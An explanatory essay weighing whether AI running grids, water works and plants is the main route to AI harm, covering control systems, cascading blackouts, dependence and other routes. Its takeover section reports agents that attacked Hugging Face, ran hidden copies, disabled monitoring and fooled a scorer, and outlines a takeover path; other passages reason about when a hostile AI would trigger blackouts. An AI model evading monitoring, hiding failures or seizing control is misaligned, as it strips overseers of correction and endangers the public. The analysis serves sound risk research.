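# AI in Critical Infrastructure: Is It the Main Route to Harm, and Would Widespread AI Defend Against It?

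## What the two claims say and how plants and grids are controlled

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, fuel, transport, communications and health care. Computers have opened valves and switched breakers in these systems for decades. Operators are now adding artificial intelligence, and two claims about the consequences lead to opposite advice.

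The first claim is that machines will first or mainly do serious harm through the AI systems that operators put in charge of power grids, water works and industrial plants. The second is that widespread benign AI systems would detect a hostile one and stop it. The first claim, if true, is a reason to keep AI away from the controls, while the second, if true, is a reason to use more of it, at least for defense.

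Mark Bailey, who heads a department for AI and cyber studies at the US National Intelligence University, explains the concern behind the first claim in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*. Older automation followed fixed rules, such as opening a particular circuit when demand spikes. A machine-learning model applies patterns from its training data, and its output may surprise operators in conditions the data never covered, such as an unprecedented heat wave. Bailey gives the example of a grid model that selects cutting off a whole region as the "optimal" choice, even if this sets off failures elsewhere. He does not rank this danger against other ways AI could do harm, so his column supports the claim that such harm is possible but does not establish that it is the main route.

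The answer also depends on what counts as AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, defines it very broadly as any system that turns machine and human inputs into predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That definition covers the fixed logic inside an ordinary industrial controller, so AI would have been running waterworks for a long time and the first claim would lose its point. The dispute is about systems that learn from data, which the agencies also concentrate on. These are machine-learning models, large language models, and AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions without approval of each one.

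### Three meanings of "main route"

A route to harm can be the main one because it is the earliest, the most probable, or the most destructive. One route can be the earliest and most probable while another is the most destructive. Suppose, for example, that AI-run plants have a 20% chance each year of causing an accident that kills ten people, and some other route has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million. The plant accident is 200 times as likely in any year and has a more than 99% chance of happening first. But the plants cause two expected deaths a year, and the other route causes a thousand.

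So the first AI accident at a water works settles which route came earliest, but it is only a little evidence about which is most probable and almost none about which is most destructive. The threshold for "serious" also matters. If only events with a thousand deaths count, the plants in this example are not a route to serious harm, however often they fail.

### Three roles for an AI system

In a hypothetical example, a town's water plant adds chlorine to the water before pumping it out, and one night the dose rises far too high.

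In one version of the story, the water company had bought an AI system to choose the dose. A sensor drifted until its readings no longer resembled the training data, and the model raised the dose. This is an example of installed AI, a system that an operator has deliberately given a part in running a plant or network. Installed AI can do damage by failing, as it did here, or by turning hostile. A hostile AI acts against the people it affects, whether because of its own aims, a faulty objective or a malicious user's orders.

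In another version, the company had bought no AI. An AI agent running on someone else's computers broke into the works and changed the dose, and no human had chosen the target. Alternatively, a criminal gang chose the works in the hope of a ransom and used an AI system for part of the attack.

The town gets the same water in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. The company can remove its installed AI or cap the dose it may choose, but neither step protects against an outside agent. Police can make arrests if a gang is responsible, but not if a sensor has drifted.

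Strictly speaking, the first claim is only about AI installed in infrastructure. When attackers use AI against a plant that has none, the attack is evidence that infrastructure is a tempting target, but not much evidence that putting AI in charge is dangerous. People who argue for the claim often conflate the two risks.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. CISA lists a mundane way for this loss to begin, in which an AI system's false alarms distract operators, who then make mistakes.

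In the second claim, "detect and stop" involves several steps. A defensive AI is one that people use to find weaknesses, detect intrusions or counter another AI system. It has to watch the right place, recognise what it finds there, and act or alert someone who can, all before the damage is done. Having many AI systems does not ensure any of this, since a thousand benign ones drafting letters in the water company's office would not be monitoring the chlorine pump. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicts that AI will bring operators both better tools for detecting and responding to cyber threats and new cyber threats. Which effect is larger depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent it.

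### How a physical process is run

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and moves physical equipment, unlike office IT, which handles email and invoices. According to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, the basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures something physical. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again.

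When the sensor at the water works shows that chlorine in the outgoing water is slightly below the set point, the controller speeds up the dosing pump a little. The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps, motors or breakers. According to NIST, cycle times for such loops range from milliseconds to minutes. People choose the set points and limits, and the loop makes each correction without waiting for anyone's approval.

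They do this from a control room, through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which lets operators watch and command many controllers at once. A central server collects readings from each controller at fixed intervals (NIST's examples are five seconds and sixty seconds), shows them on the operators' screens, and sends back new set points. Between messages, the PLC keeps running its own loop. If the link to the control room fails, the pumps can keep running, but the operators can no longer see the process or adjust it from the control room.

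An AI system can enter this arrangement at different points. It might recommend a chlorine dose to an operator, who can reject a wrong dose before it reaches the water. If it writes set points directly, no person checks the dose first, though a PLC with a hard upper limit might still block an excessive one.

Where a process could kill people, engineers often add a safety instrumented system, a separate system that shuts the process down when a measurement passes a dangerous limit, regardless of what the main controls are doing. If the pressure in a chemical reactor climbs too high, the safety system uses its own sensor, logic and valve to detect the problem and vent the vessel. NIST associates these systems with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes, so a small water works may well have nothing comparable.

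A safety system is valuable because it is separate from the main controls. Engineers traditionally kept the two physically and logically apart, but some modern designs let them communicate, and others combine them in a single device. These designs can lead to common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. Engineers estimate a plant's risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of its layers of protection, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

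The last resort is to run the plant by hand. NIST recommends that a plant be able to step down from full automation to an emergency mode with operators more involved, and from there to manual operation with no automation. This works, at least on a small scale. In November 2023, after intruders reached the controller of a water booster station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand, according to Hammer's newsletter essay on infrastructure security. Hammer also notes that US federal rules require gas pipeline companies to rehearse their manual fallback.

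But automation weakens this safeguard. According to Hammer, remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six, which leaves four fewer people to turn valves in an emergency. Operators also get less practice running equipment manually when the software performs well in ordinary years, and CISA warns that those who rely too heavily on AI can lose the skill.

### Why a power grid can fail in seconds

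A water works with a full storage tank has some time to sort out a fault, but a power grid has very little. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the corporation that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes each of the continent's four interconnected networks as a single large machine. All the generators turn in step, and their shared speed sets the network's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises.

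NERC compares grid frequency to the water level in a utility's storage tanks. Pumps fill the tanks, customers drain them, and the level has to stay within tight limits. The spinning mass of the generators is like a small surge tank on the outlet pipe. It stores so little energy that supply has to match demand from second to second.

Some of the correction happens without any decision. Electric motors draw less power when the frequency drops. Governors, the speed controls on most generating units, feed in more energy when the frequency is low and slightly less when it is high. The regional operators, which NERC calls balancing authorities, then adjust power stations and trade electricity with their neighbours to bring the frequency back to normal.

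Linking regions together makes this easier, because losing one power station disturbs a larger grid less and neighbouring regions can share reserves. But problems in one region can also spread to others.

A failure on the grid spreads partly through the equipment meant to prevent damage. A protective relay measures conditions on a line or at a generator and opens a breaker when they pass a limit. Many relays act on local programming, without waiting for the control centre. Each disconnection may be right for the equipment it protects, but it can also lead to a cascading failure, in which the loss of one component overloads others. When a line is disconnected, the power it was carrying shifts to the remaining lines, and if they overload, their relays disconnect them too. Frequency can drive a similar chain. NERC (2019), in a petition about its frequency rules, warned that a failure to hold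 frequency can make power plants disconnect to protect themselves, possibly causing widespread blackouts.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 took less than a minute and a half from the first generator disconnection, according to a reconstruction in the trade publication Digital Substation. It began with excess voltage instead of overload. That morning, the operators' calculations had rated the system able to survive the loss of any single component. The first generators disconnected at 12:32. In the Badajoz region, more than 700 megawatts of solar power dropped out in one event, and nearly 1,000 megawatts more followed across five provinces within two seconds. The rising voltage made more plants disconnect, which raised the voltage further. The links to Morocco and then France opened. Automatic systems began cutting off customers to restore the balance, but too late to prevent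 the collapse. The blackout was complete by 12:33:29.

After a 49-member expert panel spent months investigating the causes, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid drops in generators' output. Its summary mentions neither an attacker nor an AI system, so a grid can black out from problems within the grid alone.

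The speed also limits a popular safeguard, which is letting a human operator override an AI system. Bailey recommends this, and it is sound advice at a water works. On a grid, an operator can refuse a bad recommendation beforehand and restore power afterwards. But people can't diagnose and reverse a cascade in ninety seconds, so anything that stops it in that time has to be automatic.

A grid failure also affects other infrastructure. In an example from NIST, the loss of a microwave communications network leaves grid operators without monitoring or control, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance sets off a cascade of failures. The blackout then affects oil and gas production, refineries, pipelines and water treatment. The water works from the earlier example could lose its pumps even if all its controllers were working.

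### How OT differs from office IT

Office computers and plant controllers increasingly share networks and software, but people run them differently. In an office, the main concern is the data, and restarting a machine is a normal fix. In a plant, human safety comes first and the process second, and an unplanned restart may be unacceptable because the process cannot stop. NIST notes that operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the operator need to test software updates thoroughly before installation. Some controllers lack the memory or computing power for modern security features.

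Many also have no way to check who sent a command. Their communication protocols date from a time when plants were isolated and anyone on the network was presumably an employee. Secure versions have existed since the early 2000s, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports on CISA's interviews with operators in five sectors about why the insecure ones are still in use. Cost is a large part of the reason, since upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. But some operators also feared that the security features would cause an accident. Certain protective messages have to arrive within three milliseconds, and checking signatures on a slow processor might take too long. An expired digital certificate might also make a device discard a critical safety message.

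A US government advisory hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) also lists insecure default settings and limited logging among the common weaknesses of OT products. Limited logging matters to the second claim because a defensive AI cannot find traces of an intrusion if the equipment never recorded them.

OT components also stay in use longer than office equipment. By NIST's figures, office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT components last 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. A controller that a utility installed in 2014 is still within its normal working life in 2026. This slow turnover slows the arrival of installed AI, since operators mostly modify old systems rather than build new ones. It also slows repairs. A defensive AI might find a flaw in a controller within hours, but the operator could still wait weeks for the outage needed to fix it.

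## The case that AI-run infrastructure is the main route to harm

The strongest version of the claim combines five premises:

1. Operators give an installed AI system its access, so it does not have to break in.
2. The system controls physical equipment, so an error or a hostile act can injure people directly.
3. Operators come to depend on the system, until switching it off would cause the harm they fear.
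4. Copies of one model run many sites and can fail at all of them together.
5. Competition to cut costs pushes operators to remove the people who could intervene.

A local accident needs only access and dangerous equipment, but a lasting national disaster needs most of the conditions on the list, and each extra condition lowers the odds. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The combined odds are probably higher than this calculation gives, because the premises are not independent. For example, an operator that cuts staff to save money also loses the people who could run the plant without AI, so cost pressure makes dependence on AI more likely.

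### Access without a break-in

According to *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a UK government scenario paper, an AI system could threaten humanity's survival only if it had some control over systems with significant impacts. People could give it that control, or it could gain it itself. It would then have to manipulate those systems and defeat any countermeasures. An operator that installs an AI system gives it this control, so the system doesn't have to get past the operator's defences as an outside agent would.

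In Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026), Bob Wilson, an adviser at the Info-Tech Research Group, compares an AI system that runs infrastructure to an employee, calling it a potential "accidental insider threat". An insider's commands come from a legitimate account, so defences that look for intruders may not react to them. Wilson wants companies to control who can change an AI system's settings, how those changes are tested and how quickly they can be reversed.

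People who work on grid security are already discussing how much access to give AI. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Tom Alrich, who has blogged about grid security since 2013, describes a discussion of NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, the cybersecurity rules for the North American high-voltage grid. Almost all of these standards predate generative AI and do not mention it. According to Alrich, the participants were debating how, and no longer whether, to expand the rules to allow AI in systems that monitor or control the grid. They wanted to treat an AI agent somewhat like an employee who has passed the background check and the training.

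Alrich thinks an AI agent should never have that kind of control. He argues that people accept a risky technology if they can assess the risk beforehand and trust the supplier to fix serious faults. A large language model fails both tests, because nobody can fully audit it or be sure that a repaired fault won't return in a slightly different form. He doesn't object to a model that advises an authorised person. The rules apply to systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes, and advice has no effect until someone acts on it.

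Alrich's argument about auditing is good, but he also says the grid needs 100% certainty that an agent will never invent an emergency and disconnect a line. Human operators and protective relays don't meet that standard either. A fairer test would compare the AI system's error rate with that of whatever it replaces. Alrich doesn't attempt this comparison. His examples of harmful AI, most of which he got by asking Google's AI, include a misdirected payment and a fatal self-driving car crash, but none come from a power grid.

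This premise holds only if operators let AI systems send commands or set points to equipment that can hurt people, within limits loose enough to permit a dangerous command. A model that only forecasts demand does not have this access. Advisory models are an intermediate case, because an operator who accepts every recommendation has in practice given the model control.

### Errors that move equipment

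When an AI system sends a valve a wrong command, the valve carries it out, whereas a person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told Network World that an AI system becomes part of the control system as soon as it influences a physical process, even indirectly. It then needs the same safety engineering as the rest of the controls.

One example is an algorithm that smooths noisy sensor readings and accidentally removes the faint signal of a real fault. Matt Morris, founder of Ghostline Strategies, describes a pressure valve whose normal readings slowly drift. An experienced manager might recognise the drift as an early sign of a serious problem, while an AI system might treat it as noise. Both examples are plausible but hypothetical, and the article reports no accident of either kind.

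In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier similarly worries about AI and robotics because they affect the world "in a direct, physical manner". He had just signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but he explained that he does not expect AI to cause extinction.

However, Schneier has the same worry about connected machines that contain no AI. He quotes his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, which argues that most of the risks of driverless cars already exist in internet-connected cars with drivers. Similarly, if an intruder can already control a waterworks' chlorine pump over a network, that risk exists without AI. AI-run infrastructure can be the main route to harm only if AI adds a large risk on top of it.

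The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* predicts that physical risks will likely rise as generative AI becomes embedded in critical infrastructure. But the government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* described the most advanced AI as almost entirely confined to the digital realm at that time. It predicted that the most immediate risks would come from AI systems that manipulate people or exploit software flaws.

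The physical premise holds only if a wrong command reaches dangerous equipment before a hard limit, a safety instrumented system or a person blocks it. The command must also injure someone, and many faults end in a shutdown instead. A shutdown is usually the safe outcome at a chemical reactor, but on a power grid it is the harm itself.

### Dependence and the off switch

Operators could respond to a misbehaving AI system by turning it off. According to the dependence argument, they will gradually lose this option.

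A well-known statement of the argument appeared in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy was quoting the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) criticized sensationalists for focusing on the quotation, when Joy's main concern was technology that replicates itself destructively. But Joy did see "some merit" in Kaczynski's reasoning despite his disgust at the Unabomber's methods, as the critic Woudhuysen notes in *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*.

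Kaczynski argued that people could gradually lose control to machines, even if the machines weren't malicious. As society's problems become more complex and machines become more intelligent, people let machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually, the decisions that keep the system running may become too complex for people to make. The machines are then in effective control, and people can't switch them off because "turning them off would amount to suicide". Each step is sensible when people take it, and nobody has to decide to give up control. Kaczynski presented this as one of two possibilities, the other being that people keep control of the machines.

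More recent papers apply this reasoning to the economy and infrastructure. The UK government's discussion paper argues that keeping or restoring human control becomes more expensive as production depends more on AI. AI systems might also change complex systems in ways that people don't understand, which would make the AI risky to remove. The UK government's scenario paper describes "overreliance" as one of three broad pathways to catastrophe. In this pathway, people give AI more control over critical systems until they can't reverse their dependence on it, and then they can't contain its failures.

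In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) of the Center for AI Safety apply the argument to power grids. They suggest that once AI systems are part of the grid, many people may not want an easy way to deactivate them, because an off switch would make the power supply less reliable. They also expect people to lose the relevant skills over time, since there is little reason to learn work that machines do better. They advise avoiding fully autonomous AI decision-making and keeping people involved in key decisions, so that someone can double-check any that are irreversible.

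Dependence on an AI system can cause trouble long before the system becomes impossible to switch off. Suppose that a hostile AI system at a plant would injure 100 people, and that a return to manual control would injure one person through operators' mistakes. To minimise injuries, the operators should switch the system off once they think there is more than a 1% chance that it is hostile. Now suppose that the plant cuts its staff, the remaining operators get out of practice, and a return to manual control would injure 50 people. The operators should now wait until the chance exceeds 50%, so they need far stronger evidence to justify switching off a system that is no more dangerous than before.

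This premise depends on whether plants keep another way to operate. A town can depend completely on electricity without depending on the AI system that helps manage the supply. If the older controllers still work, operators can disconnect the AI and keep the power on, much as the Aliquippa operators managed without their controller. The argument holds only if operators dismantle these fallbacks or processes become too complex for them. Bailey wrote in HSToday that some modern infrastructure is already so complex that it needs machine learning. That would be an early sign of dependence, but he doesn't name a network that would fail without machine learning.

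### One model at many sites

In another pathway from the UK government's scenario paper, called "single point of failure", one company gets so far ahead of its competitors that its model controls several key systems, or becomes the basis for the models that do. A weakness in that model then affects all of those systems. Schneier worries about the same pattern in AI and robotics, which he says are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker defeat every machine of the same type.

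If many plants use copies of the same AI model, one flaw can make them all fail at once. Suppose 50 water plants use AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure. If the failures are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one plant fails in a given year, and practically no chance that all 50 do. If all the failures come from one flaw in a shared model, there is only a 1% chance of any failure, but all 50 plants fail together. The average is half a plant failure per year in both cases.

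So copying doesn't make AI failures more common on average, but it makes them more likely to happen at many sites at once. This is worse when sites rely on each other for help. A town whose water is unsafe can bring in tankers from the next town, unless the next town has the same problem. However, the scenario paper acknowledges that a market with a few closed models may give malicious people fewer opportunities for misuse, even though a safety failure could spread further.

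Many sites can fail together only if they share a flaw and something triggers it at all of them at about the same time. A faulty update could do this, and so could a heat wave unlike anything in the training data. But plants have different equipment and local limits, which may block a bad command at one site and not at another. Operators also replace operational technology slowly, so one model would take a long time to reach most of a country's plants.

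### The pressure to remove people

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that companies that refuse to adopt AI will lose to those that do, much as a clothing company with manual looms would lose to one with industrial looms. They cite three disasters to show that competition can erode safety. Ford designed the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, rushing to compete with Airbus, introduced an automated flight system without enough testing or pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. A pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas in 1984, killing thousands, after the company had cut spending on maintenance and training.

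Bhopal is the closest comparison because the disaster happened at an industrial plant. It supports the idea that financial pressure can weaken the safeguards around dangerous equipment. But it involved no AI, so it can't show whether AI makes this problem worse. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Chernobyl, a state-run plant without international competitors, as evidence that disasters can also happen without competitive pressure.

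The competition argument doesn't fit utilities well. A town's water customers usually can't switch suppliers, so a cautious utility won't lose them to a reckless one. But it can still be under pressure to save money. Flavio Villanustre, chief information security officer at LexisNexis Risk Solutions Group, told Network World that boards see AI as a way to raise productivity and reduce costs, but that the risks may be far larger than the gains. He fears that some won't slow down until after a catastrophe. He offers no figures, so this is an informed impression of how executives behave.

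Speed may be a stronger reason than cost to hand control to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a war in which commanders would prefer less automation but hand over decisions because people respond too slowly. Grid operators have a similar problem during a cascading failure, but fixed-rule relays already make the fastest decisions. Replacing a relay's rule with a learned one would not take a decision away from a person, but it would make the relay's behaviour harder to predict.

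Removing human operators matters only where they would have caught an error in time. For example, removing the night-shift operator at a water works takes away a safeguard if the operator would have noticed and rejected an absurd chlorine dose, but it changes little if the operator approves every dose without looking.

### From a serious danger to the main one

Even if all five premises are true, other routes to harm could still be more likely or more destructive. Most of the sources for the premises don't present infrastructure as the main route to harm. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe is a failure to coordinate and stop AI races, and vital infrastructure is only one of the places where they expect AI to become entrenched. The UK government's scenario paper gives weapons and finance as examples of systems that a dangerous AI might control.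 It drew on more than 30 experts from industry and academia, but it describes its scenarios as plausible futures, not predictions. It also reports that many experts consider an existential catastrophe from AI very unlikely. The UK government's discussion paper, published to inform the 2023 AI Safety Summit, states that it does not represent government policy.

Gartner (2026), a business and technology consultancy, expects a badly configured AI system to shut down essential national services in at least one G20 country by 2028. The prediction covers "cyber physical systems", which include operational technology (OT), robots and drones. Gartner's example is a model that mistakes ordinary demand on a power grid for instability and cuts off whole regions. The AI in this forecast isn't hostile. Gartner analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be something like a flawed update script or a misplaced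 decimal.

It's hard to give this forecast much weight. Gartner's announcement gives no method or probability, and refers clients to a separate report for more. It also doesn't define "shut down", so a one-hour regional blackout and a week-long national one might both count. The forecast is about lost service, so it could come true without any deaths.

Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, a full-scale simulation of the system for testing changes, and monitoring that lets operators reverse a bad change. The override is the main remedy, and it works only if the plant can still run without the AI.

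Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, make a more detailed case for a different danger: autonomous AI agents that states build to plan and carry out cyberattacks. They think people will almost certainly have to deal with such agents long before superintelligent AI threatens society.

They expect these agents to target electricity, fuel and water because states can coerce an enemy by threatening the services civilians need. A state might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys its leadership, especially if it can't afford nuclear weapons. Both motives encourage states to deploy agents before testing them properly. A robot weapon that escapes human control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, which makes it more like an industrial accident. A software agent that has copied itself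 across many networks has no such limit, and defenders may never be sure they have found every copy.

Dubber and Lazar also respond to the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. They reply that networks are easier for software to interpret than the physical world, and that WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs from 2017, caused more than $14 billion in damage without adapting. Those attacks show that simple software can spread and do great economic damage, but not that an AI agent could pursue a military objective for months without supervision. When they wrote the paper in June 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they identified independent decision-making as the weakest of the capabilities it would need. Another objection is that states could ban these agents,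 but Dubber and Lazar think a ban would fail because states can hide cyber weapons easily and code spreads more readily than nuclear material.

If Dubber and Lazar are right, infrastructure could be where AI first does catastrophic harm, but the AI would be breaking into systems rather than running them. A waterworks that had never installed AI could still be a target. Dubber and Lazar recommend separating networks, keeping manual overrides and maintaining backups that don't need computers. The manual overrides would also help a plant whose own AI system had failed.

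## The case that other routes come first or do more harm

The agents that Dubber and Lazar describe would attack infrastructure from outside. Several other routes to mass harm involve infrastructure less, or not at all.

### Engineered pathogens

In the simplest version, an AI system gives a small group the knowledge it lacked to make a pathogen, and the group releases it to spread from person to person. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 by releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The paper argues that a similar group with AI guidance could do far more harm with a pathogen because, unlike a chemical, it copies itself. The Black Death, a natural pandemic, killed about half of Europe's population.

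This route bypasses infrastructure, and its harm can spread further than that of many plant failures. Contaminated water harms the people who drink from the affected pipes, and engineers can shut off the pumps, but people carry an infection wherever they go.

There is less evidence that AI can supply the missing skill. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some leading AI systems without biological safeguards outperform experts on many virology benchmarks. But benchmarks test knowledge, and an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not dismiss infrastructure, since cyberattacks on it are the other terrorist use of AI that they examine in detail.

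In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio imagines one person acting alone who gives a highly capable AI the explicit goal of destroying humanity and lets it find the means. He contrasts this with a nuclear bomb, which takes huge capital and expertise to build and destroys only one city or region. He wrote that AI was not yet powerful enough to carry out such a goal, so his argument is about what could happen once the recipe for a system that can is public.

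### A takeover that starts inside an AI company

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that goes first through the AI company itself.

In Cotra's account, agents begin by running hidden copies of themselves on the company's computers and disabling the monitoring that might find them. The company, unaware, keeps buying chips and training better models, which the agents recruit. As the company delegates more of its work to AI, the group of agents gains control over how the company builds its next systems. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those systems, which would let the group take power by force. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the hidden deployment within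 about six months, but she does not predict a takeover by then.

The agents on this route need the grid throughout, but they never have to break into a power station because the company pays for the electricity. They might gain control of infrastructure at the end, if governments have already handed it to the same AI systems.

Cotra's 50% is a measure of how severe the incident felt to her, not a probability. No agreed scale exists for progress towards a takeover, and the later steps may be much harder than the early ones. For example, hiding from a company's staff for years is harder than exchanging messages for a week before anyone notices. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky.

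Other details make her route more plausible. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, from a nonprofit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, reports that some of the agents later turned to OpenAI itself and gained administrator access. METR, one of the groups that investigated the incident, used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse thousands of pages of transcripts. According to Platformer, METR's researchers could not rule out that the model had lied to them, so the incident may have been worse than they found.

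### Money, persuasion and weapons

An older guide from 80,000 Hours lists seven ways in which a power-seeking AI could gain power:

- hacking
- acquiring money
- persuading or coercing individuals
- gaining wider social influence
- developing new technology
- improving its own abilities
- acquiring the capacity to destroy

The guide mentions infrastructure under hacking, where national energy grids are among the targets, and under the capacity to destroy, where an AI might attack the water and food that people need. It doesn't rank the seven, and it warns that they could interact.

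An AI system could steal money and use it to hire people for the physical work it can't do. Human hackers have already stolen $624 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ronin Network, and nobody noticed for six days. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that North Korea has taken billions through similar thefts, and suggest that an AI could use such methods to pay for copies of itself in scattered data centres. Bengio adds that an AI without a robot body could do great damage by manipulating people.

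An AI that uses theft, bribery or persuasion doesn't have to target infrastructure. It might bribe an operator at a water works, but a laboratory worker or a government official might be more useful to it. Theft and bribery don't kill many people by themselves, so this route does mass harm only by leading into another one, which makes it hard to rank. For example, if a hired courier spreads a pathogen, both persuasion and biology were necessary.

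States could also do the damage themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI will help one state develop a weapon that gives it a decisive advantage, and that its rivals will attack before the weapon is ready. A war could therefore start even if the weapon would never have worked.

They divide such weapons into two tiers. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure belongs to the lower tier, because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The upper tier includes ways to locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would threaten the victim's ability to retaliate. The tiers rank weapons by military advantage, not by how many people they would kill. A nuclear-armed country that lost its power and water might retaliate anyway, so an attack on infrastructure could lead to nuclear war.

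### Losing influence without an attack

People could also lose control of their future without any AI system attacking them. Hendrycks and colleagues extend the dependence argument from power grids to the whole economy and the armed forces. In their scenario, AI systems handle emails and paperwork first, then manage projects, departments and whole supply chains, until people have little say in the economy that supports them.

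The 80,000 Hours guide gives an example based on the work of AI researcher Paul Christiano. People can't easily measure what they want from a police force, so they give an AI system a substitute goal, such as fewer complaints. The system can then meet its goal by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Early on, people notice and adjust the goal. As the systems become more capable and interconnected, people find it harder to see what is wrong, and the systems may learn to prevent corrections.

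AI installed in infrastructure can contribute to this process but isn't necessary for it. A country could keep AI out of its plants and still lose influence to the AI systems in its banks, courts and ministries.

This route also doesn't fit a definition of serious harm that counts only deaths, because people can lose the ability to change course without anyone dying. A threshold of a thousand deaths would exclude it, though someone who cares most about humanity's long-term future might rank it first.

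### Why a hostile AI might protect the grid

An AI system that seeks lasting power has a reason to keep the electricity on. Current AI systems run on electricity from an outside grid, and people operate the power plants and make replacement parts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, writes that "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society).

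The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that humans, unlike AI, don't need a constant supply of electricity. An AI that destroyed the grid might therefore harm itself more than its enemies. It could first try to build robots to replace human workers, but people would see the robot factories and could attack them before they were finished.

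This argument works when an AI system would lose more from a blackout, on average, than it would gain. Let *V* be the value the system places on its own continued operation, *G* the value of what it expects to gain from the blackout, and *q* the chance that the blackout shuts it down for good. The blackout is worthwhile for the AI only if *G* > *qV*. If *V* is 100 and a collapse of the entire grid has a 90% chance of ending the AI, the gain has to be worth more than 90, which few gains would be.

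But a local or temporary outage carries almost no risk for the AI. A system running in Oregon keeps working during a blackout in Lisbon. If *q* is 0.1%, the gain only has to exceed 0.1. A data centre with its own power station would also lower *q*, even in a wider blackout. The AI would still depend on people for new chips, but its existing chips would keep working for some time.

The 80,000 Hours guide notes that the ability to threaten destruction is itself a way to gain power, so an AI might benefit from threatening an outage without causing one. It could credibly threaten to black out one city, though a threat to black out the whole world wouldn't be very credible if the blackout would shut down the AI too.

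*V* could also be close to zero. An AI built to destroy humanity would need to survive only long enough to finish. Bengio also discusses wireheading, named after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of its own brain and keeps pressing until it dies of hunger or thirst. His main concern is that an AI fixated on its reward would neglect the goals people gave it, but the experiments also show that a learner can pursue reward even when doing so kills it. He advises against building survival instincts into AI. Leaving them out would remove one motive for an AI to resist people, but it would also remove the AI's reason to spare the grid.

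Many of the systems that could damage infrastructure don't make this calculation. A faulty grid model, like the one in Gartner's forecast, doesn't plan for its own future, and a gang that uses AI to attack a waterworks doesn't care whether the AI survives.

Even for an AI that plans ahead, the restraint is temporary, because a self-sufficient AI would not need to keep people alive. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, together with factories, mines and robots, can maintain and expand themselves without human labour. If a plague killed everyone, such systems could keep their power plants running, mine quartz and turn it into new chips.

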